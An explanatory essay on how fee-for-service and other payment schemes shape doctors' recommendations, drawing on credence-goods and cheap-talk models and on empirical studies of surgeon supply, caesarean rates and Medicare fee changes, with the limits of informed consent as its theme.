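# Physician Financial Incentives, Supplier-Induced Demand and the Limits of Consent as a Safeguard

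## Why is consent in doubt when the adviser has a stake?

Patients usually decide on treatment with a doctor's advice, and in most health systems the doctor's income depends in some way on what the patient decides. Economists have studied this dependence since the 1960s. One of their main topics is supplier-induced demand, in which doctors create some of the demand for their own services. Lawyers and ethicists have studied the same encounter through informed consent, the rule that a doctor needs the patient's permission before treating. Both fields are relevant to how well consent protects patients when the doctor who recommends a treatment stands to gain from it.

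A sixty-year-old woman who has had back pain for a year might see a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation but only a small consultation fee for advising her to wait. The surgeon examines her, looks at the scan, recommends surgery and warns her about infection, nerve damage and the chance that the pain will persist. She thinks it over for a week and agrees. Her agreement is good evidence that she knew the main risks and accepted them for the benefit the surgeon described. It is much weaker evidence that she needed the operation, because she relied on the surgeon for that belief. If the surgeon had told her that a back like hers would probably improve by itself, she might well have declined just as freely.

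### What consent does and what it assumes

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for a treatment, given after the doctor has explained what a reasonable patient would want to know before deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces how, during the 20th century, this doctrine replaced an older ethos of trust in physicians' decisions. Hippocratic advice was to "conceal most things from the patient".

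A patient's consent authorises an operation that could otherwise be battery in law. A patient with no medical training can also stop a procedure by refusing consent, however many experts favour it. Consent counts only if the patient is informed, so the doctor has to disclose risks and alternatives that might otherwise go unmentioned.

The simplest argument for requiring consent is that it protects patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it more than their doctors do, but it adds that they tend to know less medicine. The woman with the bad back knows better than anyone how much pain she can live with and how hard a long recovery would be for her. But she has little except the surgeon's word to tell her whether surgery would relieve the pain, and her right to refuse it helps her only if she has some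 reason to refuse.

Consent can still protect a patient if she can judge the advice herself, because she would catch a bad recommendation whatever the motive behind it. If she can't, she can do well by relying on the surgeon, provided the surgeon is competent and is trying to serve her. The fee weakens her reason for relying on the surgeon's knowledge, though it doesn't affect her own.

Some philosophers would reply that the quality of her choice matters less than whether she had a fair opportunity to choose well. On this view, which the encyclopedia also reports, a patient who ignores a clear explanation has only herself to blame, and her permission may stand. That seems a reasonable account of when a doctor may proceed, but it is less convincing when the patient listened carefully to an explanation the surgeon had slanted. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* sets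 out the stricter position that false beliefs or ignorance about relevant facts compromise a person's autonomy in the decision. On either view, permission can be enough to make an operation lawful but still be poor evidence that the operation was a good idea.

### Advice that the patient cannot check afterwards

With most purchases, a buyer who took bad advice finds out. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a shopper can judge by drinking it. Economists call the first a search good and the second an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which are goods and services whose expert seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Standard examples are medical treatment, car repairs and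 taxi rides in a strange city.

Patients may still be unable to judge the advice after treatment. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) observes that a customer can usually tell afterwards whether a service solved the problem, but not whether it was necessary. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives the example of a patient who loses a healthy appendix and is afterwards as well as one whose appendix had to come out. A bad outcome doesn't prove the advice was wrong either, since a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though the dentist was right to leave it alone at the last visit. If the woman's back stops hurting within six months, the cause may be the surgery or simply time. If it still hurts, she may have been unlucky, or the operation may never have had much chance of helping.

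Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three kinds of loss that customers of such experts face. Overtreatment is an elaborate service where a simple one would have done. Undertreatment is a simple service where the customer needed the elaborate one. Overcharging is a bill for more than the expert provided. The customer's exposure to each depends on what the customer can observe. A driver who asks the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk can at least confirm that it was replaced, and may be able to see whether it was worn. The woman's scar shows her that an operation took place but not whether she needed it, so her main exposure is to overtreatment.

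In Chiu and Karni's restatement of the 1973 argument, the problem arises when the expert knows more than the customer and it is cheaper to buy diagnosis and treatment from the same person than separately. The second condition matters because a surgeon who only diagnosed would have no operation to sell.

Economists disagree about how far competition solves this problem. Chiu and Karni model two suppliers who charge the same hourly price and whose customers differ in patience and in how burdensome they find a second visit, and they find no equilibrium free of fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that experts will commit themselves to prices that make honesty worthwhile, but only if customers are alike, diagnosis and treatment are so closely linked that a customer who comes for one stays for the other, and either the customer can verify which treatment was provided or the law holds the expert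 liable for providing too little. An expert who makes the same profit on the cheap remedy as on the expensive one has no reason to misreport which is needed. Surgery meets the verification condition fairly well but the other two poorly, because patients differ widely and can often take a diagnosis elsewhere. Many doctors also do not set their own prices. In Canada, physicians generally work to a fee schedule that the government regulates (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives*).

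### Arrow on trust

A patient who cannot check the advice has to rely on the adviser. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained much of the organisation of medicine as a response to that fact. William Savedoff of the World Health Organization later credited the paper with creating health economics as a discipline.

Arrow started from uncertainty about who will fall ill and whether a treatment will work. Severe illness is too rare for patients to learn from repeated trials, as people do with groceries. Ideal insurance would cover a failure to recover as well as the cost of care. A patient with such a policy would in effect pay by results and need not worry that the doctor knew more. Since no one sells that policy, the patient looks for another guarantee that the doctor is using that knowledge on the patient's behalf. The patient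 cannot inspect the doctor's work, and so replaces "direct observation by generalized belief in the ability of the physician" and leaves the doctor much of the choice about treatment, referral and hospital care.

Society holds doctors to a standard that it does not apply to salesmen. Arrow wrote that a doctor's advice about further treatment is supposed to be "completely divorced from self-interest". He considered this norm part of what the patient pays for, although the patient can hardly check whether the doctor follows it. In a footnote, he credited the economist Francis Bator with the point that patients can get some protection by paying for further opinions.

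Arrow was describing what people expect of doctors, and he granted that the ethical compulsion is weaker in practice than in theory. He also wrote that a doctor in this position cannot act, "or at least appear to act", as if maximising income at every moment. The qualification matters for consent because, if the woman cannot assess the recommendation, she is not much better placed to assess the motive behind it. She has to rely on manner and reputation, which a surgeon with a fee at stake can display as well as a surgeon without one.

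### Duties, conflicts and forms of payment

The law turns part of Arrow's expectation into a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally for someone who depends on one's judgment. An adviser has a conflict of interest when their own interest could sway the advice they owe someone else. The surgeon in the example has a conflict of interest even if every operation they ever recommended was the right one. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court required doctors to disclose such conflicts as part of obtaining informed consent.

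How doctors are paid determines whether they have a financial incentive to do too much or too little. Under fee-for-service, doctors earn a fee for each visit, test or procedure, so they earn more by doing more. Acquatella and colleagues add that the incentive to do too much is strongest where the fee exceeds the doctor's cost of providing one more service. Where the fee is below that cost, doctors have a reason to do too little, and they mention end-of-life planning and counselling about smoking or alcohol as work that payers rarely reward. A surgeon on fee-for-service may therefore have a financial reason to operate and another to keep the conversation about alternatives short.

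Capitation is a fixed payment per patient per period. Each additional service uses up time or money and brings in no extra revenue, so the doctor gains by doing less. Capitation also makes healthy patients more attractive than sick ones. A salary does not vary with the number of services, so a salaried surgeon gains nothing directly by operating. But Acquatella and colleagues list other temptations of fixed revenue: sparing effort, avoiding costly patients and referring too many of them elsewhere.

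Self-referral means sending a patient to a facility or service in which the referring doctor has a financial interest, such as a scanning centre the doctor partly owns. This interest creates an incentive to refer more patients, which can influence even a doctor whose pay for the consultation doesn't depend on what they recommend.

Actual contracts often mix these forms. Robinson (2001), in *Theory and Practice in the Design of Physician Payment Incentives*, describes several blends, including capitation with separate fees for selected services. Mixing can weaken an incentive in one direction, but it is hard to think of a scheme in which the patient's choice would affect neither the doctor's income nor the doctor's workload. How strongly doctors respond is an empirical question, but a patient can tell from the direction of the incentive which advice deserves more scrutiny. This is usually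 advice to have something done under fee-for-service and advice to wait under capitation.

Consent is less useful against the second kind of advice because the requirement applies to interventions. A surgeon must ask before operating, which lets the patient refuse, but a doctor who never mentions a costly treatment doesn't have to ask for consent, so the patient has no chance to object.

### Supplier-induced demand

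In a textbook market, buyers decide what they want and sellers respond. If sellers can change what buyers want, demand is no longer independent of supply, and more surgeons could lead to more surgery even if the population's health stays the same. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) traces the concept to *Supplier-Induced Demand* (Evans, 1974). Economists now commonly use Thomas McGuire's definition, in which a doctor induces demand by influencing what care a patient asks for "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". This covers steering a patient away from useful care as well as toward useless care, and the motive need not be money. Johnson, for example, counts tests that a doctor orders mainly to avoid being sued as induced demand.

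Persuasion alone does not count as supplier-induced demand. A doctor who persuades a reluctant man to treat his high blood pressure, believing that treatment will prevent a stroke, has raised demand and may have earned a fee, but has also done a doctor's job. Johnson describes moving a patient's demand toward the patient's own optimum as one of a physician's responsibilities.

In *Physicians as Agents*, Pauly (1980) describes a "perfect agent", a doctor who chooses exactly what the patient would choose with the doctor's knowledge. He gives two reasons why real doctors fall short. One is ignorance, including ignorance of how much the patient values health relative to other things, and the other is self-interest. Only self-interest leads to induced demand in McGuire's sense, so an honest mistake does not count. The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* uses the term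 more broadly, to include doctors with no financial motive whose poorly informed patients defer to them.

Not every profitable influence on the amount of care is inducement. *Physician agency* (McGuire, 2000) distinguishes inducement from two other ways doctors affect quantity. A doctor can set the amount of a service that the patient cannot resell, in effect offering a course of treatment to take or leave. A doctor can also vary the quality of care, which no contract fully specifies. Both are possible even when the patient fully understands the options. Inducement, by contrast, influences what the patient wants and depends on the patient knowing less than the doctor.

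This makes inducement hard to prove. Johnson points out that a researcher would ideally compare the amount of care a patient received with the amount the doctor privately thought best, which nobody can observe. Studies instead have to infer inducement from how treatment changes when fees, doctors' incomes or patients' knowledge change. A patient cannot make that comparison because she sees only her own case. McGuire's definition also excludes advice that a doctor sincerely believes, even when the fee has shaped it. A surgeon whose confidence in back surgery has grown along with the income from it may sincerely recommend an operation, and the patient is no better protected than if the surgeon had known it was not the best treatment for her.

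## How can an adviser bend a decision that the patient still makes?

A surgeon cannot operate on a woman with a bad back until she agrees, so a surgeon who wants to do more operations has to influence what she believes about her back. Some economic models explain how hard a doctor will try to persuade patients when persuasion is profitable but unpleasant or risky. Others explain why a patient would listen when she knows that the doctor gains if she agrees.

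### How far a doctor will push

McGuire and Pauly (1991) developed a general model of how much demand a doctor chooses to induce. The doctor in the model likes income and free time and dislikes inducing demand. A doctor who induces none is a perfect agent for the patient. Inducing more demand brings in more income, but it also takes time and adds to the doctor's discomfort. Each extra dollar matters less as income rises, while the discomfort keeps growing, so at some point further inducement isn't worth it to the doctor.

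Hirth and Chernew (1999), in *The Physician Labor Market in a Managed Care-Dominated Environment*, build on this model and write out the stopping point. Suppose a doctor has n patients and chooses a level of inducement I, which leads each patient to accept X(I) services. Each service earns a margin m and takes time t. Let y be the value to the doctor of one more dollar, h the value of one more free hour, and d the discomfort that a little more inducement adds. If the number of patients is fixed, the doctor stops where

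n × X′(I) × (m·y − t·h) = d

The left side is the number of extra services that a little more persuasion produces, multiplied by each service's value to the doctor after subtracting lost time.

Patients can also leave, and Hirth and Chernew assume that some will if they come to think their doctor too aggressive. As the doctor induces more demand, total volume therefore rises to a peak, then falls once the overtreatment is so blatant that departures outweigh the extra services. A doctor who dislikes inducing demand stops short of the peak, because near it there is almost no extra income to make up for the discomfort. A doctor who feels no discomfort, such as a surgeon who sincerely believes in a profitable operation, may reach the peak, because only the loss of patients holds the volume down.

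When doctors lose patients for an outside reason, such as a rival health plan, their income falls and their free time grows. They then value money more and leisure less, so in most versions of the model they push their remaining patients harder. Hirth and Chernew think it likely that the patients most averse to aggressive treatment leave first. Those who remain are then less likely to leave when the doctor recommends more. Doctors cannot make up their losses this way forever, because even trusting patients will accept only so much treatment.

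### Why a fee cut can raise or lower volume

A fee cut gives a doctor a reason to do more, to recover lost income (the income effect), and a reason to do less of what now pays less (the substitution effect). Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises.

A surgeon who does 400 operations a year at $1,000 each earns $400,000, ignoring practice costs. In this example, an income of Y gives the surgeon utility of −1/Y, which rises with income but soon flattens out, and the effort and unease of each operation reduce utility by a fixed amount c. With a fee of p and a volume of X, income is pX, and the surgeon chooses X to maximize −1/(pX) − cX. One more operation adds 1/(pX²) to the utility from income and subtracts c. Setting the two equal gives X = 1/√(pc), so volume varies as the fee to the power −1/2.

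If the fee falls by 10%, to $900, volume is multiplied by 1/√0.9, a rise of about 5.4%. The surgeon does about 422 operations and earns roughly $380,000. At the old volume, she would have earned $360,000, so the extra operations recover about half of the lost income.

With logarithmic utility, however, one more operation adds 1/X to the surgeon's utility whatever the fee, so the income and substitution effects cancel and volume stays at 400.

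McGuire and Pauly's two benchmark cases are the extremes of the income effect. With no income effect, every dollar is worth the same to the doctor, who maximises profit net of effort and unease. With a very strong income effect, the doctor aims at a target income and makes up all the income lost to the fee cut. The table applies all four cases to the same surgeon. For the profit-maximising case, it assumes that the cost of one more operation rises in proportion to volume, because with a constant cost the surgeon would have no reason to stop at any particular number.

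| How the surgeon values income | Operations after a 10% fee cut | Income after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar worth the same | 360 | $324,000 |
| Logarithmic utility | 400 | $360,000 |
| Utility of −1/Y | about 422 | about $380,000 |
| Target income | about 444 | $400,000 |

McGuire later reviewed the evidence and rejected the target-income hypothesis, but he found support for the view that doctors do not purely maximise profit. Doctors therefore probably fall between the extremes of targeting an income and maximising profit, and in that range theory alone cannot predict whether a fee cut will raise or lower the volume of care.

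In the third row, 22 more people a year have an operation after the fee falls, although nobody's back has got worse. Each of them listened to an explanation and agreed. In the first row, 40 people who would have had surgery at the old fee don't have it, perhaps because the surgeon now tells them to wait. Neither group could detect the fee's effect during the consultation.

Most doctors have more than one line of work and more than one payer. When one insurer cuts its fee, both effects encourage the doctor to do more for everyone else's patients, because that work now pays relatively better and the doctor has income to recover. For the insurer's own patients the two effects conflict, and the result depends a good deal on the insurer's share of the doctor's income. If the insurer provides 5% of a surgeon's income, a 10% fee cut lowers that income by 0.5%, compared with 5% if it provides half.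 At 0.5%, the income effect will be too weak to notice.

### Which responses point to inducement

Suppose an insurer raises its fee for knee operations, and surgeons respond by doing more knee operations and fewer hip operations. Johnson points out that doctors would shift toward better-paid services even if their patients were fully informed, so this change alone doesn't show that surgeons are talking patients into knee surgery. A surgeon who cannot change what patients want can still decide which operations to offer and on what terms, and has reason to offer more of those that pay more.

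A loss of income that leaves relative fees unchanged is a better test for inducement. A surgeon in a shrinking town, for example, might lose a tenth of their patients. If patients are fully informed and the surgeon maximises profit, the surgeon was already doing every operation worth doing at the going fee, so the loss gives no reason to treat the next patient differently. But if the surgeon can induce demand, discomfort had held them back from some operations that patients would have accepted, and those operations look more attractive after a bad year. If the remaining patients start having more surgery each, it is reasonable to suspect inducement.

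However, a flat response doesn't rule out inducement. As Johnson notes, the test is for inducement and an income effect at the same time. Doctors who induce demand but have no income effect would induce just as much in a bad year as in a good one.

The volume of care can also rise with the number of doctors for innocent reasons. When more doctors open practices, patients travel and wait less, and may go more often. *Physician-Induced Demand for Medical Care* (Green, 1978) argued that market data alone could never separate this response from persuasion by doctors. Its own test, on data from US states, could not reject a model in which doctors set their prices but do not influence demand. Later researchers turned to large fee changes, especially by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, because these affect doctors' incomes enough for an income effect to show.

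### Why a patient would believe a biased adviser

McGuire and Pauly's model assumes that persuasion works. Pauly (1980), in *Physician Information and the Consumer's Demand for Care*, observed that if patients believed everything their doctors told them, only scruples would stop doctors from raising demand to the level that maximised their incomes. But a patient who knows about the fee can allow for it, for example by giving less weight to what her surgeon tells her if she thinks surgeons generally exaggerate.

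*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information an adviser conveys when their interests differ from those of the person they advise. It models cheap talk, which is advice that costs nothing to give and that the recipient cannot check. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to test the honesty of language models and sets out a simple numerical version of it.

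Let s be the severity of the patient's condition, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the adviser knows s. After hearing the advice, the patient chooses an amount of treatment a, where 0 might mean no treatment and 1 major back surgery. The patient's payoff is −(a − s)², so she does best when treatment matches severity. The adviser's payoff is −(a − s − b)², so the adviser always wants b more treatment than is best for her. The patient knows the size of this bias.

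Exact advice cannot work when the adviser has a bias of 0.12. If the patient believed whatever number she heard, an adviser who saw a severity of 0.40 would report 0.52. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.12. The adviser would then report 0.64, she would subtract more, and they would never reach a point where both were content to stop.

Vague advice can be credible because it makes small exaggerations impossible. The adviser can report only which of several intervals the severity falls in, and the patient then chooses the midpoint of that interval. This requires an adviser who sees a severity on the boundary between two intervals to be indifferent between reporting the two. The adviser's ideal treatment at the boundary must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it.

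With a bias of 0.12, each interval has to be 0.48 longer than the last. Two intervals, of lengths 0.26 and 0.74, fill the scale and leave no room for a third, so the adviser can credibly say only that severity is below 0.26 or above it. The patient chooses 0.13 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. At a severity of exactly 0.26, the adviser would like 0.38, which is 0.25 from both.

The adviser has no reason to lie under this arrangement. If severity is 0.20, the adviser would like a treatment of 0.32. The patient would choose 0.63 after hearing "above" and 0.13 after hearing "below". Since 0.13 is closer to 0.32, the adviser says "below".

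As the bias shrinks, the advice becomes finer. At 0.01 the adviser can distinguish seven intervals. At 0.25 or more even two will not fit, and nothing the adviser says is credible. (The proof of the general theorem turned out to contain errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired without changing the result.)

These are the most informative outcomes possible. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the patient ignores it, and babbling is the only equilibrium if the adviser wants the same action whatever the facts. A surgeon who wanted to operate on everyone could tell a wary patient nothing useful. The surgeon in Crawford and Sobel's model can communicate because surgeon and patient partly agree. Both want more treatment for worse backs.

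### What discounting costs and when it fails

Patients who correctly allow for the adviser's bias are not overtreated on average. Everyone who hears "above" gets a treatment level of 0.63, which is the average severity in that group. This is far too much for someone with a severity of 0.30 and far too little for someone with a severity of 0.95. The adviser's bias therefore makes these patients' treatment less accurate without increasing it overall.

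The lost accuracy can be worse than the bias. In the worked case, a patient who correctly discounts the advice has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 0.19. If she let the adviser decide, she would get 0.12 too much treatment, or a slightly smaller excess at the top of the scale, where treatment cannot go above 1. So by the model's measure, her suspicion, though justified, leaves both her and the adviser worse off than if she handed over the decision.

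Patients in this model receive too much treatment on average only if some of them discount the adviser's report too little. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, add patients who take the report literally. Suppose a share α of patients is naive, the adviser cannot tell who they are, and severity has no upper limit. In the equilibrium they study, the adviser reports the true severity plus b/α. With a bias of 0.12 and half the patients naive, every report is 0.24 too high. Sophisticated patients subtract 0.24 and learn the true severity. Naive patients get 0.24 too much treatment, twice the excess the adviser wanted, which is why the adviser doesn't exaggerate further.

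In this equilibrium, sophisticated patients benefit from the presence of naive ones. If the naive share falls to a quarter, the exaggeration doubles to 0.48, so those who are still naive fare worse. If the scale has a maximum, the adviser also runs out of room to exaggerate severe cases and has to be vague about them. The range of cases described vaguely grows as the naive share shrinks. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching naive people about bias can reduce the information that advisers pass on, whereas reducing the bias does not have this drawback.

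A patient can also correctly discount advice for the adviser's bias and still end up with the option the adviser prefers. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser knows only one thing that the patient doesn't, so a patient who learned which option the adviser wanted could work out which was best for her. The adviser's advantage is rarely so limited in medicine. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies an adviser who knows how each of a range of actions would turn out. The patient knows the result of doing nothing and the general tendency of the alternatives, but not how any particular one would work for her. If she learns the result of one action, she can infer a little about similar actions and less about dissimilar ones.

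Aybas and Callander find an equilibrium in which the adviser recommends exactly what the adviser would choose with full authority, and the patient accepts even though she knows the recommendation serves the adviser. She would prefer something slightly different, but she can't be sure how the alternatives would turn out, and the recommended action at least beats doing nothing. The woman with the bad back might suspect that a smaller operation would suit her better than the one her surgeon favours, but if she has no idea how the smaller one would turn out for her, it can be rational to accept the larger. This equilibrium doesn't exist in every setting, because a recommendation sometimes reveals enough about the alternatives for the patient to improve on it.

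### Refusal as a limit

Often, a doctor recommends a treatment and the patient accepts or refuses it. *Demand Inducement and the Physician/Patient Relationship* (Dranove, 1988) showed how refusal can restrain a doctor who both diagnoses the illness and sells the treatment. *Issues in the Industrial Organization of the Market for Physician Services* (Gaynor, 1994) describes the model as a two-stage game. The doctor first chooses a policy for when to recommend treatment, which amounts to a reputation. The patient then judges how ill she is from the recommendation and her beliefs about that policy. She is more likely to agree if the doctor has a reputation for honesty, so the doctor recommends needless treatment only up to the point where the extra revenue equals the revenue lost through a worse reputation.

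Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with backs like hers need an operation, and a patient will accept one if the chance that she needs it is at least 50%. An honest surgeon recommends 30 operations. If a surgeon recommended surgery to all 100, patients would learn nothing from the recommendation and would refuse, since each would have only a 30% chance of needing the operation. But a surgeon could recommend it to the 30 who need it and 30 who don't. All 60 would rationally agree, because half of them would need it. The right to refuse therefore reduces the number of needless operations from a possible 70 to 30. If patients required a 75% chance, the surgeon could add only ten.

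This fits Dranove's predictions about when patients will resist. As Gaynor lists them, patients will resist when the condition is not acute, when they know more, or when the treatment offers less benefit or involves more expense, time, discomfort or risk for them.

With 60 operations, though, the patients as a group gain nothing from the surgeon's advice, because the needless operations cancel out the useful ones. Anyone who foresaw this would not make an appointment. Calcott (1995) includes this second restraint in *Can we test for supplier-induced demand by comparing informed with uninformed consumers?*, where the doctor has to be credible enough for patients to accept treatment and useful enough for them to come in the first place. In his worked example, 60% of the less informed patients who come are ill and the doctor treats 62.5%, so at least one treatment in 25 is unnecessary. Calcott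 (1999), in *Demand inducement as cheap talk*, found that inducement appears only for some values of the model's parameters.

The type of treatment also matters. De Jaegher and Jegers (2001), in *The physician–patient relationship as a game of strategic information transmission*, conclude that inducement is a concern only for an expensive treatment that cures several conditions equally well, when a cheaper one would be the better choice for some of them. A likely reason is that if the expensive treatment cured only one condition, a patient with a different one would notice that it hadn't worked. They too find an equilibrium in which the patient restrains the doctor and the market for the treatment doesn't collapse.

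All of these restraints depend on patients knowing roughly how often their doctor recommends needless care. But patients usually can't tell afterwards whether an operation was necessary, so a surgeon might overtreat for years without getting a reputation for it. Second opinions help, and Gaynor reports a simulation by the economist Lise Rochaix in which a fairly small number of informed patients was enough to make doctors behave better toward everyone. He also notes that insurance weakens the motive to shop around, because patients who pay little of the bill save little by finding a more honest doctor.

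### The options that the adviser leaves out

A patient can veto only the options that the adviser puts forward. Suppose the woman, if she knew everything, would rate the operation at 6 out of 10, living with the pain at 4 and a six-month exercise programme at 8. The surgeon describes the operation accurately, with all its risks, but doesn't mention the programme. She agrees to the operation, and given what she knows she is right to, because refusing would leave her at 4. The surgeon hasn't exaggerated anything, so she has no exaggeration to discount.

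Her veto guarantees her only the value of refusing, which here is 4. If her pain grew until living with it rated only 1, she would accept almost any operation that offered some relief, and the surgeon would have more freedom to choose which one. A veto therefore tends to be weakest for the patients who are suffering most.

She can ask about alternatives, and informed consent law requires the surgeon to mention them, but the surgeon still has a good deal of control over which ones come up and how promising they sound. Hearing that exercise programmes exist would not help her much. As in Aybas and Callander's model, an option whose results she cannot predict is a gamble, and the surgeon has offered her something more definite. To choose the programme with any confidence, she would need to hear about it from someone who knows how backs like hers respond to it and has no financial interest in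 the operation.

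## Does payment per service change what doctors recommend?

Economists test for supplier-induced demand by looking for cases in which doctors' financial incentives change but patients' health does not. They have compared cities with many and few surgeons, years with more and fewer births, periods before and after a fee reform, and doctors on salary with doctors on fee-for-service. In most of these comparisons, payment affects how much care patients receive, but the size of the effect varies widely. Fee cuts have raised the volume of care in some studies and lowered it in others.

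### Cities with more surgeons

If surgeons can create demand for their own work, a city that gains surgeons should have more operations, because each surgeon has fewer patients and more reason to persuade them. Fuchs (1978), in *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*, compared areas of the United States in 1963 and 1970 and found that 10% more surgeons per head led to about 3% more operations per head. Fees also seemed to rise with the supply of surgeons, although in an ordinary market more sellers should lower prices.

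However, surgeons choose where to live, and areas where many well-insured people need surgery will attract them. Fuchs tried to account for this with two-stage least squares. He first predicted the number of surgeons in each area from features, such as hotel receipts, that might attract surgeons but should not make anyone need an operation. He then related the number of operations to the predicted number of surgeons instead of the actual number. Johnson reports that Cromwell and Mitchell (1986) used a similar method with more data and smaller areas, and found only 1.3% more elective surgery for the same 10% increase in surgeons.

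The method fails if hotel receipts are connected with surgery other than through the number of surgeons, for example because people in attractive cities have more generous insurance. *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) tested the method on births. Obstetricians may affect how a baby is delivered, but they have almost no effect on whether a couple conceives. The method nevertheless indicated that more obstetricians led to more births. Dranove and Wehner traced this result to two likely faults. The predictors in the first step did not properly separate the supply of doctors from the demand for them, and the second step did not allow adequately for women who live in one area and give birth in another. A town with a large maternity hospital, for example, has many obstetricians and many deliveries even without any persuasion by doctors. The same faults could account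 for some or all of Fuchs's 3%.

Even if a higher density of surgeons does increase the use of care, easier access could be the reason. *Explaining the Association Between Surgeon Supply and Utilization* (1992) used Medicare claims from four surgical specialties to separate first visits from later care. In areas with more surgeons, more people saw one for the first time, but patients who had seen one did not receive more services afterward. Persuasion by surgeons should mostly affect care after the first visit, so this result suggests that appointments were easier to get.

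Studies in other countries disagree. In a master's thesis on sixteen hospital treatments in the Netherlands, Mocking estimated that 1% more physicians meant 0.1% to 0.7% more patients if the additional physicians were all paid fee-for-service. The effect depended on how the physicians were paid, which is hard to explain by access alone, but doctors paid by fee may also work longer hours. According to the literature review in *Physician agency in China*, French doctors provided more services per consultation as their numbers grew, while Norwegian studies found no inducement under similar fees and regulations.

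### Years with fewer births

Gruber and Owings (1996) studied a loss of income that had little to do with where doctors chose to live. American fertility fell between 1970 and 1982, which left obstetricians with fewer deliveries. They earned more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, so they could recover some of the lost income by doing more caesareans.

Obstetricians performed modestly more caesareans when fertility fell. A 10% fall in fertility raised the chance that a birth would be a caesarean by about 0.6 percentage points, or six more operations in every 1,000 births. Johnson, who counts this among the best evidence on induced demand, reports that the extra caesareans replaced about a tenth of the lost income. Obstetricians may have recovered more in ways the study did not measure.

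The result is more informative than a response to a fee change would be, because the relative pay for the two kinds of delivery had not changed. A less busy obstetrician also has more time to wait out a slow labour, which should have led to fewer caesareans.

The pattern did not last. Between 1989 and 1996 fertility fell by another 10%, yet the caesarean rate fell by about 13%. Managed care was spreading in those years and removed much of the financial reward for choosing a caesarean, which may have hidden any inducement. The earlier relationship may also have been weaker than it looked.

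The women in the earlier period presumably all agreed to their operations, and most had a medical reason for them. Nobody could have identified the six in 1,000, and those women and their obstetricians may not have known that falling birth rates had anything to do with the operations.

### Fee cuts that raised volume and fee cuts that lowered it

Medicare's fee changes are useful for studying this question because they are made for reasons unrelated to any one patient, and Medicare patients make up a large part of many doctors' practices. Rice (1983) studied a 1976 change in Colorado that lowered fees in Denver relative to the surrounding areas. Doctors in Denver responded by providing more services. Johnson points out that what patients paid may have changed at the same time, and that Rice had too few years of data to check whether trends in Denver and the surrounding areas already differed.

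Yip (1998) studied heart bypass surgery after Medicare cut fees for procedures it considered overpriced. Surgeons did more bypass operations on both Medicare and privately insured patients, and on average recovered about 70% of the income they had lost. The surgeons who lost the most income increased their volume the most, as one would expect if they were trying to make up the loss. Nguyen and Derrick (1997) found that doctors across specialties responded to the same reform about as strongly as the doctors Rice studied, but the response was statistically significant only among the fifth of doctors with the largest cuts.

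Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, produced the opposite result. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999) found that a 10% higher Medicaid fee for caesareans led to 8.4% more of them among Medicaid patients. NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* attributes the contrast to the share of a doctor's income at stake. Some doctors specialise in Medicare patients, whereas Medicaid patients are usually a small part of a practice, so the substitution effect dominates when Medicaid fees change.

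The 8.4% figure has not held up well. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* replicated the analysis with the original data and found that trends coinciding with the fee changes explained much of the effect. The original sample had also mistakenly left out several births. In the corrected analysis, paying $1,000 more for a caesarean raised the caesarean rate by about one percentage point. *Hospital and physician prices and treatment choice in labor and delivery* found a larger effect, with a $100 increase in the gap between caesarean and vaginal delivery fees raising the rate by 0.55 percentage points. But the rate was already nearly 30%, so most of the decision still depended on other things.

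*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) is the largest study of a general fee change. In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89. Fees rose in counties merged with higher-fee areas and fell in those merged with lower-fee areas, typically by less than 2%. Clemens and Gottlieb compared the affected counties with similar ones in states where nothing had changed, and allowed for different trends in urban and rural areas. They found that a 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care per Medicare patient.

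The response took several years to build up and came almost entirely from more intensive services, with little change in the number of services or patients. Healthcare Economist's *Medicare Fees and Physicians' Medicare Service Volume* (2010) summarises similar findings by Hadley and Reschovsky (2006), who estimated that a 10% higher Medicare fee was associated with 1% to 6% more Medicare patients and 10% to 17% more intensive service.

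The table compares three of these studies by applying the results of each to a 10% fee cut. This assumes that fee increases and cuts have equal and opposite effects. Clemens and Gottlieb tried to test that assumption, but their data were inconclusive.

| Study | Change in volume | Change in revenue from these services |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, medical services | +6.1% | −4.5% |
| Rice, surgery | +2.7% | −7.6% |
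| Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, caesareans | −8.4% | −17.6% |
| Clemens and Gottlieb, all care | −15% | −23.5% |

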